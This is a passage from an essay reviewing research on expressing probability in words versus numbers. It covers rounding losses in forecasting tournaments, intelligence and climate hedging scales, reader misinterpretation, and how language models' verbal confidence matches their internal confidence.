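Among ordinary forecasters, skill was the strongest predictor of how many categories a person could use. People who had answered more questions, worked in a team or taken a one-hour course in probabilistic reasoning could also use more. Education, numeracy and scores on several tests of thinking style made no detectable difference after controlling for skill. This is encouraging for organisations whose staff dislike numbers, because an hour of training costs much less than hiring different people.

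However, a loss can be too small to detect without being zero, and it is easier to detect in people who made more forecasts. Lewis argues in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* that undetected losses are the most likely explanation for the low counts. A forecaster who can't reliably distinguish 42 from 43 percent may still choose the more accurate number slightly more than half the time. Rounding would remove that small advantage, and a significance test on a few hundred questions could easily miss the loss.

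### When rounding improves a forecast

Rounding helped ordinary forecasters by some measures at the extremes of the scale. When they gave probabilities below about 14 percent or above 86 percent, replacing these with the category midpoints improved the Brier score by 0.5 percent at the median but made the mean 3.4 percent worse. The median logarithmic score improved by 7.5 percent. Superforecasters' Brier scores in the same categories worsened by 32 percent at the median.

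Overconfidence is the likely reason. Someone who says "0 percent" about events that happen 5 percent of the time has an expected Brier score of 0.050. Moving those forecasts to the midpoint, about 7 percent, improves the score to 0.048. If the events happened only 2 percent of the time, the same change would worsen the score, because 2 is closer to 0 than to 7.

The same reasoning works for any category. Suppose its average forecast is right, but only a fraction *β* of each difference between forecasts is real, so that forecasts ten points apart describe events whose frequencies are 10*β* points apart. If *V* is the variance of the forecasts within the category, replacing them all with their average changes the expected Brier score by

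(2*β* − 1)*V*.

This equals the full loss from the variance formula when *β* is 1. When *β* is 0, the differences between forecasts are noise, and rounding gains that same amount. Rounding therefore helps only when less than half of the difference between forecasts is real. Even then the gain may be small. niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, imagines a forecaster called Omar who gives probabilities such as 24.566 percent but can't tell events apart within any ten-point range. Rounding away these digits would improve his Brier score by about 0.0008.

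*Recalibration* corrects overconfidence better than rounding does. It replaces each stated probability with the frequency at which similar forecasts have come true, so different forecasts stay distinct. Suppose a forecaster gives half of a set of events a 1 percent chance and the other half 13 percent, when the true frequencies are 5 and 13 percent. Rounding every forecast to 7 percent improves the expected Brier score by 0.0012 on the first half and worsens it by 0.0036 on the second. Recalibrating 1 percent to 5 percent improves the score by 0.0016 on the first half and leaves the second unchanged. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) proves that, if the categories have to stay, assigning each one the observed frequency of its events gives the lowest Brier score.

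Recalibration needs a track record. If a forecaster has said "1 percent" twenty times and none of the events happened, the true frequency could still be 10 percent. Pulling extreme forecasts towards the middle is a crude safeguard for such cases, and it requires no data.

### Rare events

On the official scale, 0.1 percent and 4 percent are both "remote", although the second risk is forty times the first. As in the earlier disaster example, the difference hardly affects the Brier score. The Brier score can also hide great skill at forecasting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which half the questions are as uncertain as coin flips and half are about events that happen 5 percent of the time. Always forecasting these base rates gives an average score of 0.149, and perfect foresight on the rare events improves it only to about 0.125.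 The paper recommends reporting calibration and the logarithmic score as well. But if some outcomes in the data are wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by capping extreme probabilities than by reporting the true ones.

A scale can separate small risks if its categories have equal widths in *log-odds* instead of percentage points. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), and with base-2 logarithms, adding one unit of log-odds doubles the odds. A probability of 0.1 percent has log-odds of about −10.0, and 4 percent has −4.6. That gap of 5.4 units is more than nine times the width of "even chance", which covers 0.6. Log-odds also make it simple to update on evidence, because by Bayes' rule, a clue that is twice as probable if the event is coming as if it isn't adds one unit, whatever the starting probability. niplav argues for measuring precision in log-odds because categories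 five percentage points wide treat 96 and 99.99999 percent as no more different than 51 and 54.99999.

If each boundary on a scale has ten times the odds of the one before, boundaries at about 0.1, 1, 9, 50, 91, 99 and 99.9 percent make eight categories. This scale separates 0.1 from 4 percent but puts 10 and 49 percent in the same category. If forecasts are evenly spread, rounding to this scale adds nearly nine times as much to the Brier score as rounding to eight equally wide categories. It suits someone guarding against rare disasters, but not someone whose break-even probability is 30 percent.

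The 2015 official scale has narrow end categories, which cut the superforecasters' mean loss from 40.4 to 6.1 percent but leave "likely" and "unlikely" with wider ranges. Friedman and colleagues note that the scale made most forecasts worse even as the average loss fell.

### The false-precision objection

Many intelligence officials would object that a figure such as 63 percent suggests more knowledge than anyone has. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words by saying that numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers mislead people in this way. They recruited 407 national security officials, most of them military officers, and 3,017 members of the public.

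In their first experiment, participants read about a proposed operation, such as a hostage rescue, with the chances given either in words or in matching numbers ("likely" or 65 percent). Among the 199 officials who considered only the hostage rescue, those who saw numbers supported the raid less, and waiting for more information more, than those who saw words. This is the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Average support for the raid was 4.52 out of 7 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. The other 208 officials, who considered three kinds of operation, showed no clear overall difference in support for acting. The experiment couldn't establish whether the extra caution was wise, since the operations were fictional and had no outcomes.

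The second experiment gave the sceptics better support. Participants estimated the chances that various statements were true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014, using either percentages or seven phrases. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser then converted the percentages into the same seven categories, so that neither group benefited from giving finer answers. Officials who had used percentages scored 14 percent worse than those who had used phrases, and members of the public scored 11 percent worse. Those who used percentages gave extreme answers more often. Officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for the phrases. The size of the gap in scores depends on what the phrases meant to the people who chose them, and under two other interpretations it was 6 or 8 percent among officials. The weakest assessors accounted for most of the gap, and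 there was no significant difference among participants with better-than-median scores.

This is a reason to be careful when asking people for numbers, but not a reason to round a number that already exists. The participants who chose phrases had not written down a percentage that could be rounded, and the list of phrases may have steered them away from 0 and 100. A language model that writes "99%" when asked for its confidence could have a similar problem. But a developer who converts a probe's score into "likely" is rounding an existing number, which loses information as it did with the tournament forecasts.

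Training may also reduce the overconfidence without any loss of detail. In a later study of 1,894 national security officials, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

Lewis suggests answering the objection by reporting how firm an estimate is along with the estimate. A forecaster might give a 12 percent chance of famine and add that another five hours of work would probably move the figure by six points. Rounding to 10 percent conveys that uncertainty less clearly and carries an error of one-sixth into any later calculation that uses the number. Lewis accepts that this approach is excessive for small matters, such as telling a friend when you'll be back from town.

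### AI forecasts

The tournament losses come from a simulation in which Friedman and colleagues rounded people's numerical forecasts afterwards. An analyst who had to choose a word might have chosen a different category from the one rounding assigned, and a reader might have misunderstood the word, so the percentages measure only the loss from rounding. The forecasters were also human volunteers, looking only 76 days ahead on average.

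No study appears to have measured what AI forecasts lose when they are rounded to verbal categories, but AI systems now forecast well enough for the answer to matter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. On the forecasting platform Metaculus that summer, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If rounding affects these systems as it affects people of similar skill, a scale of two or three words would waste much of their ability.

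Training can make rounding lose more information. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 7,076 questions about news events, with a reward based on the score of each probability. On 965 new questions, rewarding the logarithmic score cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.110 to 0.043. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. Rounding their forecasts would therefore correct less miscalibration, and more of those forecasts would be far from the midpoint of a broad category. However, the researchers clipped every probability to between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, so training did not reward the model for distinguishing a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

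In the closest AI experiment, *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six models questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and varied the scale on which they stated confidence in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78 and 92 percent of its reports, so most of the coarsening happened before anyone could round the numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68 percent of the questions and was right on only 79 percent of those. For every model, confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, while 0 to 5 was the worst of the five scales tested. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the 0–20 reports weren't rounded versions of the 0–100 reports.

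## How people read hedges and numbers, and what they do with them

Seven words can replace exact probabilities with little loss of accuracy, but only if readers know what the words mean. In 1951 Sherman Kent found that even the people who had approved an intelligence estimate disagreed about its meaning. Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the US government's main intelligence forecasts. That March, an estimate warned that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A few days later, Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to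 80 percent.

Unlike the Bay of Pigs report, the Yugoslavia estimate was not based on a single probability, because its authors had agreed on a phrase but not on the odds.

### Kent's scale

Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to solve the problem by fixing the meanings of a few phrases. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence in intelligence work could support. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five categories:

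| Phrase | Probability | Give or take |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent wanted analysts to reserve "possible" for events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't estimate. He wanted them never to modify the word, which ruled out "serious possibility".

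Kent's colleagues resisted the scale in several ways. Some, whom he nicknamed the "poets", believed that writing about speculative matters could convey only a general impression, and they valued phrases such as "may well" for their looseness. They also argued that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise writer's meaning, which Kent admitted and deplored. Other officials laughed at the chart or never looked at it. Synonyms kept appearing, such as "we believe" for "probable" and "we doubt" for "probably not", and nobody could tell the head of the CIA that his preferred phrase wasn't on the list. Photo-interpreters liked fixed scales but had their own, using "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for roughly what he called "almost certain". In its introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts to quantify such judgments "did not prevail".

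Many organisations have since adopted official scales, but the scales don't match. Teigen compares several of them in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022). With Kent's scale and the American one from the forecasting study added, the official meanings of "likely" are:

| Scale | "Likely" |
|---|---|
| Kent (as a synonym for "probable") | 63–87% |
| US intelligence, 2015 | 55–80% |
| NATO intelligence, 2016 | 60–90% |
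| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% |

American intelligence analysts and the climate panel use "likely" for different ranges of probability. The analysts' range includes a 58 percent chance but not a 95 percent chance, while the panel's includes 95 percent but not 58. An AI system that learns from both kinds of document, or a user who reads both, therefore has no single official meaning to rely on.

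### What readers take the words to mean

Mosteller and Youtz (1990), in *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions*, compiled 20 studies of 52 expressions, with participants who included students, physicians and science writers. The average probability that participants assigned to most expressions varied only modestly between studies. They also found that "very" roughly halves the distance to the end of the scale, so if "likely" means 70 percent, "very likely" means about 85.

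The exception was "possible". Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which its meaning ranged from 17 to 89 percent, with an average of 42. Kent had noticed that the word causes trouble because some people use it for anything that isn't impossible and others only for low odds, while adjectives such as "serious" or "great" make it mean high odds.

People can disagree widely about what a word means even when the average interpretation is stable. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to interpret the words on the American intelligence scale. In sentences from intelligence reports, "likely" meant 73 percent on average and "unlikely" 29 percent. Without the sentences, the averages were 75 and 22. But the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers are, was 13 points for "likely" and 21 for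 "unlikely". According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews found that each person tends to interpret a word consistently, but one person's "likely" may start at 50 percent and another's at 75. Other studies dispute that individuals are consistent.

People also differ in how they interpret probability words about health. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that includes 24 studies of such words, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84 percent on average and "rare" to mean 10 percent, with wide variation around both. If a doctor uses "rare" for a risk of one in a thousand, the average reader will overestimate the risk a hundredfold.

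The squared-error formula for rounding, (*p* − *q*)², also gives the loss from this disagreement. Suppose a writer uses "likely" for a calibrated probability of exactly 70 percent. If readers' interpretations have the average and spread that Wintle and colleagues found, the expected Brier score is about 0.018 worse than it would be with the number. For "unlikely" and a probability of 30 percent, it is about 0.043 worse. Rounding evenly spread probabilities to seven equal categories worsens the score by only 0.0017. By this rough estimate, misreading loses ten to twenty-five times as much accuracy as rounding, so adding more words to a scale would address the smaller problem. The estimate may be too low for words on their own, because some participants had seen the official numbers.

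### Why the same word changes its meaning

In experiments that Ulmer and colleagues review, people took the same probability word to mean a higher probability when the event was more common. A "likely" snowfall in the Alps in January therefore sounds more probable than a "likely" one in October. Reading the word this way is sensible if the reader thinks it is vague and fills in the rest from experience. But if the speaker has already taken the base rate into account, the reader counts it twice.

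Severity has a similar effect. People interpreted "possible" as more probable when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. This is plausibly because speakers soften bad news, so a patient who hears that deafness is "possible" may suspect that the doctor means "probable". That adjustment would be a mistake if software had chosen the word by probability alone. A worse outcome already lowers the break-even probability, so a reader who also raises their estimate of the probability will take too many precautions.

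Training doesn't reliably remove these effects. Wintle and colleagues cite a study of weather forecasters who had learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases but were still influenced by context. In research on climate reports, readers' interpretations of hedges correlated with their ideology and their beliefs about climate change. But in their own study of intelligence reports, Wintle and colleagues found no correlation between political orientation and best estimates.

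Readers don't treat "unlikely" as the mirror image of "likely", although official scales usually do. Lichtenstein and Newman (1967), in *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities*, asked 188 people about 41 phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, when the mirror image would have been 0.21. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz, in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, found the same pattern more generally: positive expressions were closer to 50 percent than their negatives, except for expressions containing "chance".

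People also disagree more about negative terms, as the larger spread for "unlikely" shows. Wintle and colleagues suggest that people get less practice judging what "unlikely" should mean because they notice events that happen more than events that don't. This disagreement is a problem for warnings, because many risks that justify a precaution have probabilities well below 50 percent.

### Definitions and numbers in the sentence

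A report can clarify its hedges by defining them in a table or by putting the numbers in the sentence. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues compared these methods using the climate panel's scale. *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) describes the first of their studies, from 2009. Participants read sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probabilities the authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also consult the official table, and others saw the numbers inside the sentences, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]". The last group came closest to the intended meanings. Later studies, including one with samples from 24 countries and 17 languages, also favoured putting the numbers in the sentence.

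Wintle and colleagues report that the table of definitions did not help readers in one of the later studies. People's best estimates fell within the official range 19 percent of the time with the table and 21 percent of the time with no definitions. Putting numbers in the sentence raised this only to 30 percent. On average, people took "likely" to mean 54 percent, although the panel defines it as more than 66 percent. In another study, participants followed a link to the table only one time in eight.

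The climate panel's scale is unusually confusing because its categories overlap. "Likely" officially runs to 100 percent, so it includes everything that is "very likely". Wintle and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the American intelligence scale, whose categories don't overlap. They randomly assigned participants to four formats and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that each report's authors might have meant. To measure overlap, they divided the number of percentage points that a participant's range shared with the official range by the number that the two ranges covered together. Someone who answered 1 to 15 percent for an official range of 5 to 20 shared 10 points out of 19, an overlap of 53 percent.

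| What participants saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word and a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with a pop-up definition | 40% | 65% |
| The word and its range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with the link or the pop-up ever used it. Those who did had overlaps of 44 and 49 percent, still far below the 66 percent for brackets. A help page explaining a chatbot's hedges could have the same problems.

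Mandel and Irwin criticise this measure of overlap because it penalises precise readers. Someone who takes "even chance" to mean 45 to 55 percent, when the official range is 40 to 60, scores only 50 percent for agreement despite making no mistake. When they recalculated the results with a measure that doesn't penalise precision, agreement was higher in every format, but brackets kept their advantage.

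Their own experiment, with 1,202 people from Canada and the United States, also tested the numbers without the word, a format earlier studies had left out. Participants saw NATO's scale and then read a forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. It gave the chance that half of them would survive, or that half would die, as "likely" or "unlikely", as the matching numerical range, or as both. Among those who had seen the full scale, 40 percent of the people who read only the word gave a best estimate within the official range, compared with 69 percent of those who read the word and the range together and 69 percent of those who read only the range.

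Participants who saw only the words interpreted them poorly. Their median interpretations of "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50 percent. Almost a quarter of them answered exactly 50, compared with 5.5 percent of those who saw the word and the range and 2.6 percent of those who saw only the range. The forecast concerned half of the civilians, which may have suggested that figure, but those who saw numbers read the same forecast and rarely gave that answer. About one in ten of the people who saw only words gave roughly 50 percent as their lowest, best and highest estimate. Mandel and Irwin think some of them couldn't translate the word into a number.

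Numbers greatly reduce misreading, but even with the range in front of them, about three in ten people gave a best estimate outside it. In both this experiment and Wintle and colleagues' study, people who were better with numbers agreed more closely with the official scale.

If a number already conveys the probability, adding a word may be useless or even harmful. Mandel and Irwin describe an earlier study in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some saw only a figure, such as "up to 1 in 10", and others also saw a word, such as "common". Both groups overestimated the risk, but those who saw the word overestimated it far more.

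The order of the word and the number also matters. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments on the word "unlikely", which people tend to associate with outcomes that never happen. This tendency persisted when people read "unlikely [20% chance]" but disappeared when they read "20% chance [unlikely]", and their answers then fell fairly evenly above and below the correct one. A designer who keeps the word should therefore put the number first.

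Another approach is to define each word by what readers already think it means. Wintle and colleagues built such a scale by setting the boundary between two neighbouring words where the average participant was equally likely to use either. The method has trouble with extreme probabilities. Participants put "almost no chance" higher and "almost certainly" lower than the official scale does. No ordinary phrase clearly meant a risk below 1 percent, so someone guarding against a rare disaster needs a number.

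### What a word adds to the probability

Even if everyone agreed on what probability each phrase meant, the choice of phrase would still influence decisions, because many phrases draw attention either to the event happening or to it not happening. Psychologists call this *directionality*. For example, "there is some chance that it will work" draws attention to success, while "it is doubtful that it will work" draws attention to failure. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment about a medical treatment. Almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would be effective as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability.

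A reader could understand the intended number and still respond to the hint, so this effect is hard to classify as a wrong, rounded or misread probability. Drawing on work by Teigen and Brun, Mandel and Irwin describe such phrases as implicit recommendations for action. They warn that these phrases could bias policy in fields such as intelligence that aim to stay neutral.

In a footnote, Kent describes the same difficulty with a 30 percent chance of something important. On his scale, this is "improbable", but he thought the word would sound much more negative than the analyst intended. For example, a forager who is told that a mushroom with a 30 percent chance of being poisonous is "unlikely to be poisonous" could eat it and die. "There is some chance that it's poisonous" is just as accurate and leads the forager to leave it alone.

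Numbers are more neutral but not completely so, because a choice tends to look better when it is described by its chance of success rather than its chance of failure. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, describing deaths instead of survivors made no detectable difference to the probabilities people reported. But they measured interpretation, and the treatment experiment shows that people can interpret two phrases alike and still choose differently.

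A word such as "likely" can also convey that an analyst has only a rough impression and no exact number. Teigen studies such "surplus" meanings and objects to treating words merely as poor substitutes for numbers. Numbers can signal roughness too. Ulmer and colleagues note that listeners generally take round numbers as approximate, so a speaker can acceptably report 52 percent as "50 percent," but reporting 50 percent as "52 percent" would be misleading. A range such as "60 to 70 percent" makes the imprecision explicit.

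Between 2004 and 2011, analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit put scores out of ten next to their verbal hedges, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, which they thought would look like scientific measurements. They grew used to the scores, and the unit found that the numbers made people pay more attention to the judgments.

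Hedges also affect how much people trust a speaker over time. In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility when they turned out to be wrong. Trust in speakers who had hedged was more resilient. A hedge can therefore be useful even if the reader never turns it into a probability, as long as the speaker doesn't hedge everything.

### The preference paradox

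People tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them in numbers. Mandel and Irwin call this the "communication mode preference paradox" and trace it to several studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s. Words are easier to produce, and speakers often believe that their audience can't handle numbers. Speakers may also like the protection of words, because it is hard to prove that "a serious possibility" was wrong, whereas anyone can check a long series of 70 percent forecasts against what happened.

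Even people who work with numbers strongly prefer to express uncertainty in words. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of tweets by the US National Weather Service, in which 99.9 percent of the probabilistic forecasts used words. But Ulmer and colleagues report that speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tend to prefer numbers when they need precision, and more so when the consequences are serious.

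An AI developer has little reason to follow the speaker's preference for words. A program can produce "70 percent" as easily as "likely", and users benefit from a record that anyone can check. The belief that audiences can't handle numbers has more basis, since people who are less comfortable with numbers do misunderstand them more often. But Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that replacing the number with a word would leave most readers worse informed.

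### Whether a better reading leads to a better decision

Most of these experiments measured whether readers recovered the intended number, not whether they made good decisions. Words support good decisions better than one might expect from the figures above.

Suppose readers' interpretations of "likely" follow a bell curve with a mean of 73 percent and a standard deviation of 13 points, and the true probability is 70 percent. If acting is worthwhile above 50 percent, only about 4 percent of readers will make the wrong choice. If acting is worthwhile only above 80 percent, about 30 percent will act when they shouldn't. When "unlikely" describes a true probability of 30 percent and a precaution is worthwhile above 10 percent, about 18 percent will fail to take it. These words work well for people who only need to know whether something is more likely than not, but badly for people whose break-even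 point is elsewhere in the range of interpretations.

Numbers can also change decisions without clearly improving them, as when officials became more cautious in the hostage-rescue experiment. Evidence that people understand a number better therefore doesn't establish that they will make better decisions with it. This difference is easier to see in the experiments with AI users, because those tasks have correct answers.

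### People reading a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers. They used multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and short trivia questions with a version of GPT-4o. Participants read each answer with the model's usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They did not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

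People generally overestimated the models' accuracy and had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 at this, while participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' explanations left out most of the information in their internal confidence that could have helped a reader.

The choice of questions may partly explain the overestimation. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spanned levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50 to 63 percent of them right. A participant who expected the models to be as accurate as they are on a more typical set would have been too optimistic. But this doesn't explain the poor discrimination, since someone who overestimates accuracy overall can still give higher probabilities to correct answers than to incorrect ones.

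In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanations. People responded strongly to the hedges. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Mean discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when participants saw only the answer and the hedge. A long, fluent explanation can therefore undo some of a hedge's effect.

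Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a better system by keeping only the trials in which the hedge matched the model's confidence, so that "not sure" went with low confidence and "sure" with high confidence. In those trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The original explanations had not varied with the model's confidence, so even three crude phrases that did were enough to produce this improvement.

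The matched hedges did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions, though. Participants mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the answers they had rejected. Decision theory predicts that hedges will not help in this situation. Suppose a model's answer to a question with four options has a 40 percent chance of being right. The other three options share the remaining 60 percent, so a participant with no other information has a 20 percent chance with each, and the model's answer is still the best choice. The hedges would have been useful if participants could have looked something up, asked an expert or left the question blank.

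### Marking the uncertain parts

An answer with several claims can be reliable in one place and doubtful in another, and a single hedge for the whole answer hides this. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more local information helps. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions. Each came with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answer. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw the same text with one of three additions:

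- a bar with a single uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score
- red highlighting on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67 to 73 percent. Agreement rose from 83 to 89 percent when the AI was right and from 52 to 57 percent when it was wrong. Because half of the AI's answers were wrong, the two increases almost cancelled out in their effect on accuracy, which was 65 percent with the highlighting and 66 percent without it. If 90 percent of the answers had been right, the same increases would have raised accuracy from about 79 to 84 percent, but only because people would have agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. They would have been no better at finding its mistakes.

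The diagram had a different effect. Participants who saw it followed links on 32 percent of the questions and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 56 and 34 percent in the group with no uncertainty information. They were also less confident in their own answers. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that the diagram discouraged people from checking answers independently. However, participants who saw it accepted wrong answers no more often than the other group and were about as accurate. The checks they skipped may not have helped much on questions this difficult. One participant who reported careful web searches and great confidence got only half of the answers right.

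The single score did no better. Accuracy in that group was 62 percent, which was not significantly different from the others.

The three displays differed in more than their level of detail, so the result doesn't show that fine detail makes people gullible. The highlighting came from token probabilities, which can be low for an unusual but correct word and high for a familiar error. The other two displays used scores that the model generated when prompted. Because the three signals weren't finer and coarser versions of one another, Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. The researchers also deliberately kept the overconfidence that current methods produce. An answer with little red highlighting can look as though it has been checked, even if the highlighting is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

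Small differences in wording can also matter. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. An impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

### When finer information helps

More detail about uncertainty helps a reader who can use it to decide what to check. A report might contain ten claims, two that each have a 40 percent chance of being wrong and eight that each have a 5 percent chance, and its reader might have time to check only two. If all ten are marked "likely", the reader has to pick at random and will find 0.24 errors on average. If the claims are ranked from most to least doubtful, the reader can check the two weakest and will find 0.8 on average. The ranking would work just as well if the model understated every risk by half, because this reader needs only discrimination,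 not calibration.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that picks out the doubtful parts of a long answer, ranks them by priority, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests what to do about it. Eighteen people used both this tool and a display of ordinary confidence cues, with a limited budget for checking. They checked more efficiently with U-Lens and found the work less demanding. The study was small and the displays differed in many ways, so it can't establish which feature helped, but it suggests that people make better use of uncertainty when they can see what to do next.

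A reader with a single decision to make, such as whether a 3 percent risk justifies a precaution, needs a calibrated number in the same sentence as the claim, before any verbal hedge. Ranking the claims in an answer by how doubtful they are doesn't help, because all of them may be safe enough to accept, or all may be too risky. If the reader's break-even probability is far from any value the model might report, one well-understood word is enough. If the reader can't check the answer, choose an alternative or wait, even a perfect probability won't change what they do.

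## How language models put confidence into words

A hedge helps a reader only if the model hedges more when it is less confident, and nothing in how language models work guarantees that. A model generates "probably" the same way it generates any other word. Whether it does so may depend on its confidence in the answer, but it also depends on how people write in similar texts and on what earned a high reward in training.

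Ulmer and colleagues trace the problem through three stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, in which the use of confidence words varies by genre. In the text they sampled, "100 percent" was especially common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who said they were certain. "50 percent" was more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. In the second stage, developers train the model on example conversations. Three of the four public collections that Ulmer and colleagues checked contained more phrases that strengthen a claim, such as "I am sure", than phrases that weaken it, although many phrases were ambiguous.

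In the last stage, people compare answers and developers train the model to write the kind people prefer. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which reward models, the programs that predict these preferences, scored plain statements above statements with strengthening phrases and gave negative scores to statements with weakening ones. Dropping "probably" can therefore raise the reward even when the model's confidence in the answer hasn't changed. Another study they cite found that this stage worsened the calibration of token probabilities but improved the calibration of stated percentages.

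The social setting also affects how models express confidence. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while having them play different roles. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When they played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms.

### How far the words stray from the confidence

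In 2024 Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva proposed a way to measure the mismatch between how confident a model is and how certain it sounds, which Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) explain in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. A model's confidence in a claim is the share of its repeated answers that don't contradict the claim. The claim's *decisiveness* is how certain it sounds, which another language model estimates from the wording. *Faithfulness* is 1 minus the gap between the two. If seven out of ten repeated answers don't contradict a claim that sounds 95 percent certain, the gap is 0.25 and the faithfulness is 0.75.

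To get an overall score, researchers sort the answers into ten confidence bands and weight each band equally. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness is close to 1 in the top band and close to 0 in the bottom one. A score of 0.5 therefore means that the wording carries no information about the model's confidence. The 2024 study found that even strong commercial models often sounded confident when their repeated answers disagreed.

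Faithfulness measures how well a model's wording matches its probabilities, even if those probabilities are wrong. A model that repeats a misconception ten times out of ten is perfectly faithful if it sounds certain. Yona and colleagues think this makes faithfulness a realistic goal, because a model may be unable to detect that its answer is false, but its wording could still indicate whether it would give the same answer again.

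The measure relies on how people read hedges, so it may misjudge a model that uses them consistently but in its own way. Such a model might, for example, always write "perhaps" when it is almost certain. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility on 13 models and 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences where it appeared, then used that average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by an average of 0.11 within the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set, so a reader who had learned what its hedges meant in one subject would often misread them in another.

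The values were also close together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, their standard deviation within a set of questions was only 8 percent of their average, although models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. Most models did rank their hedges in a similar order across subjects, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user of that model would learn something from seeing a hedge, but not much from its wording.

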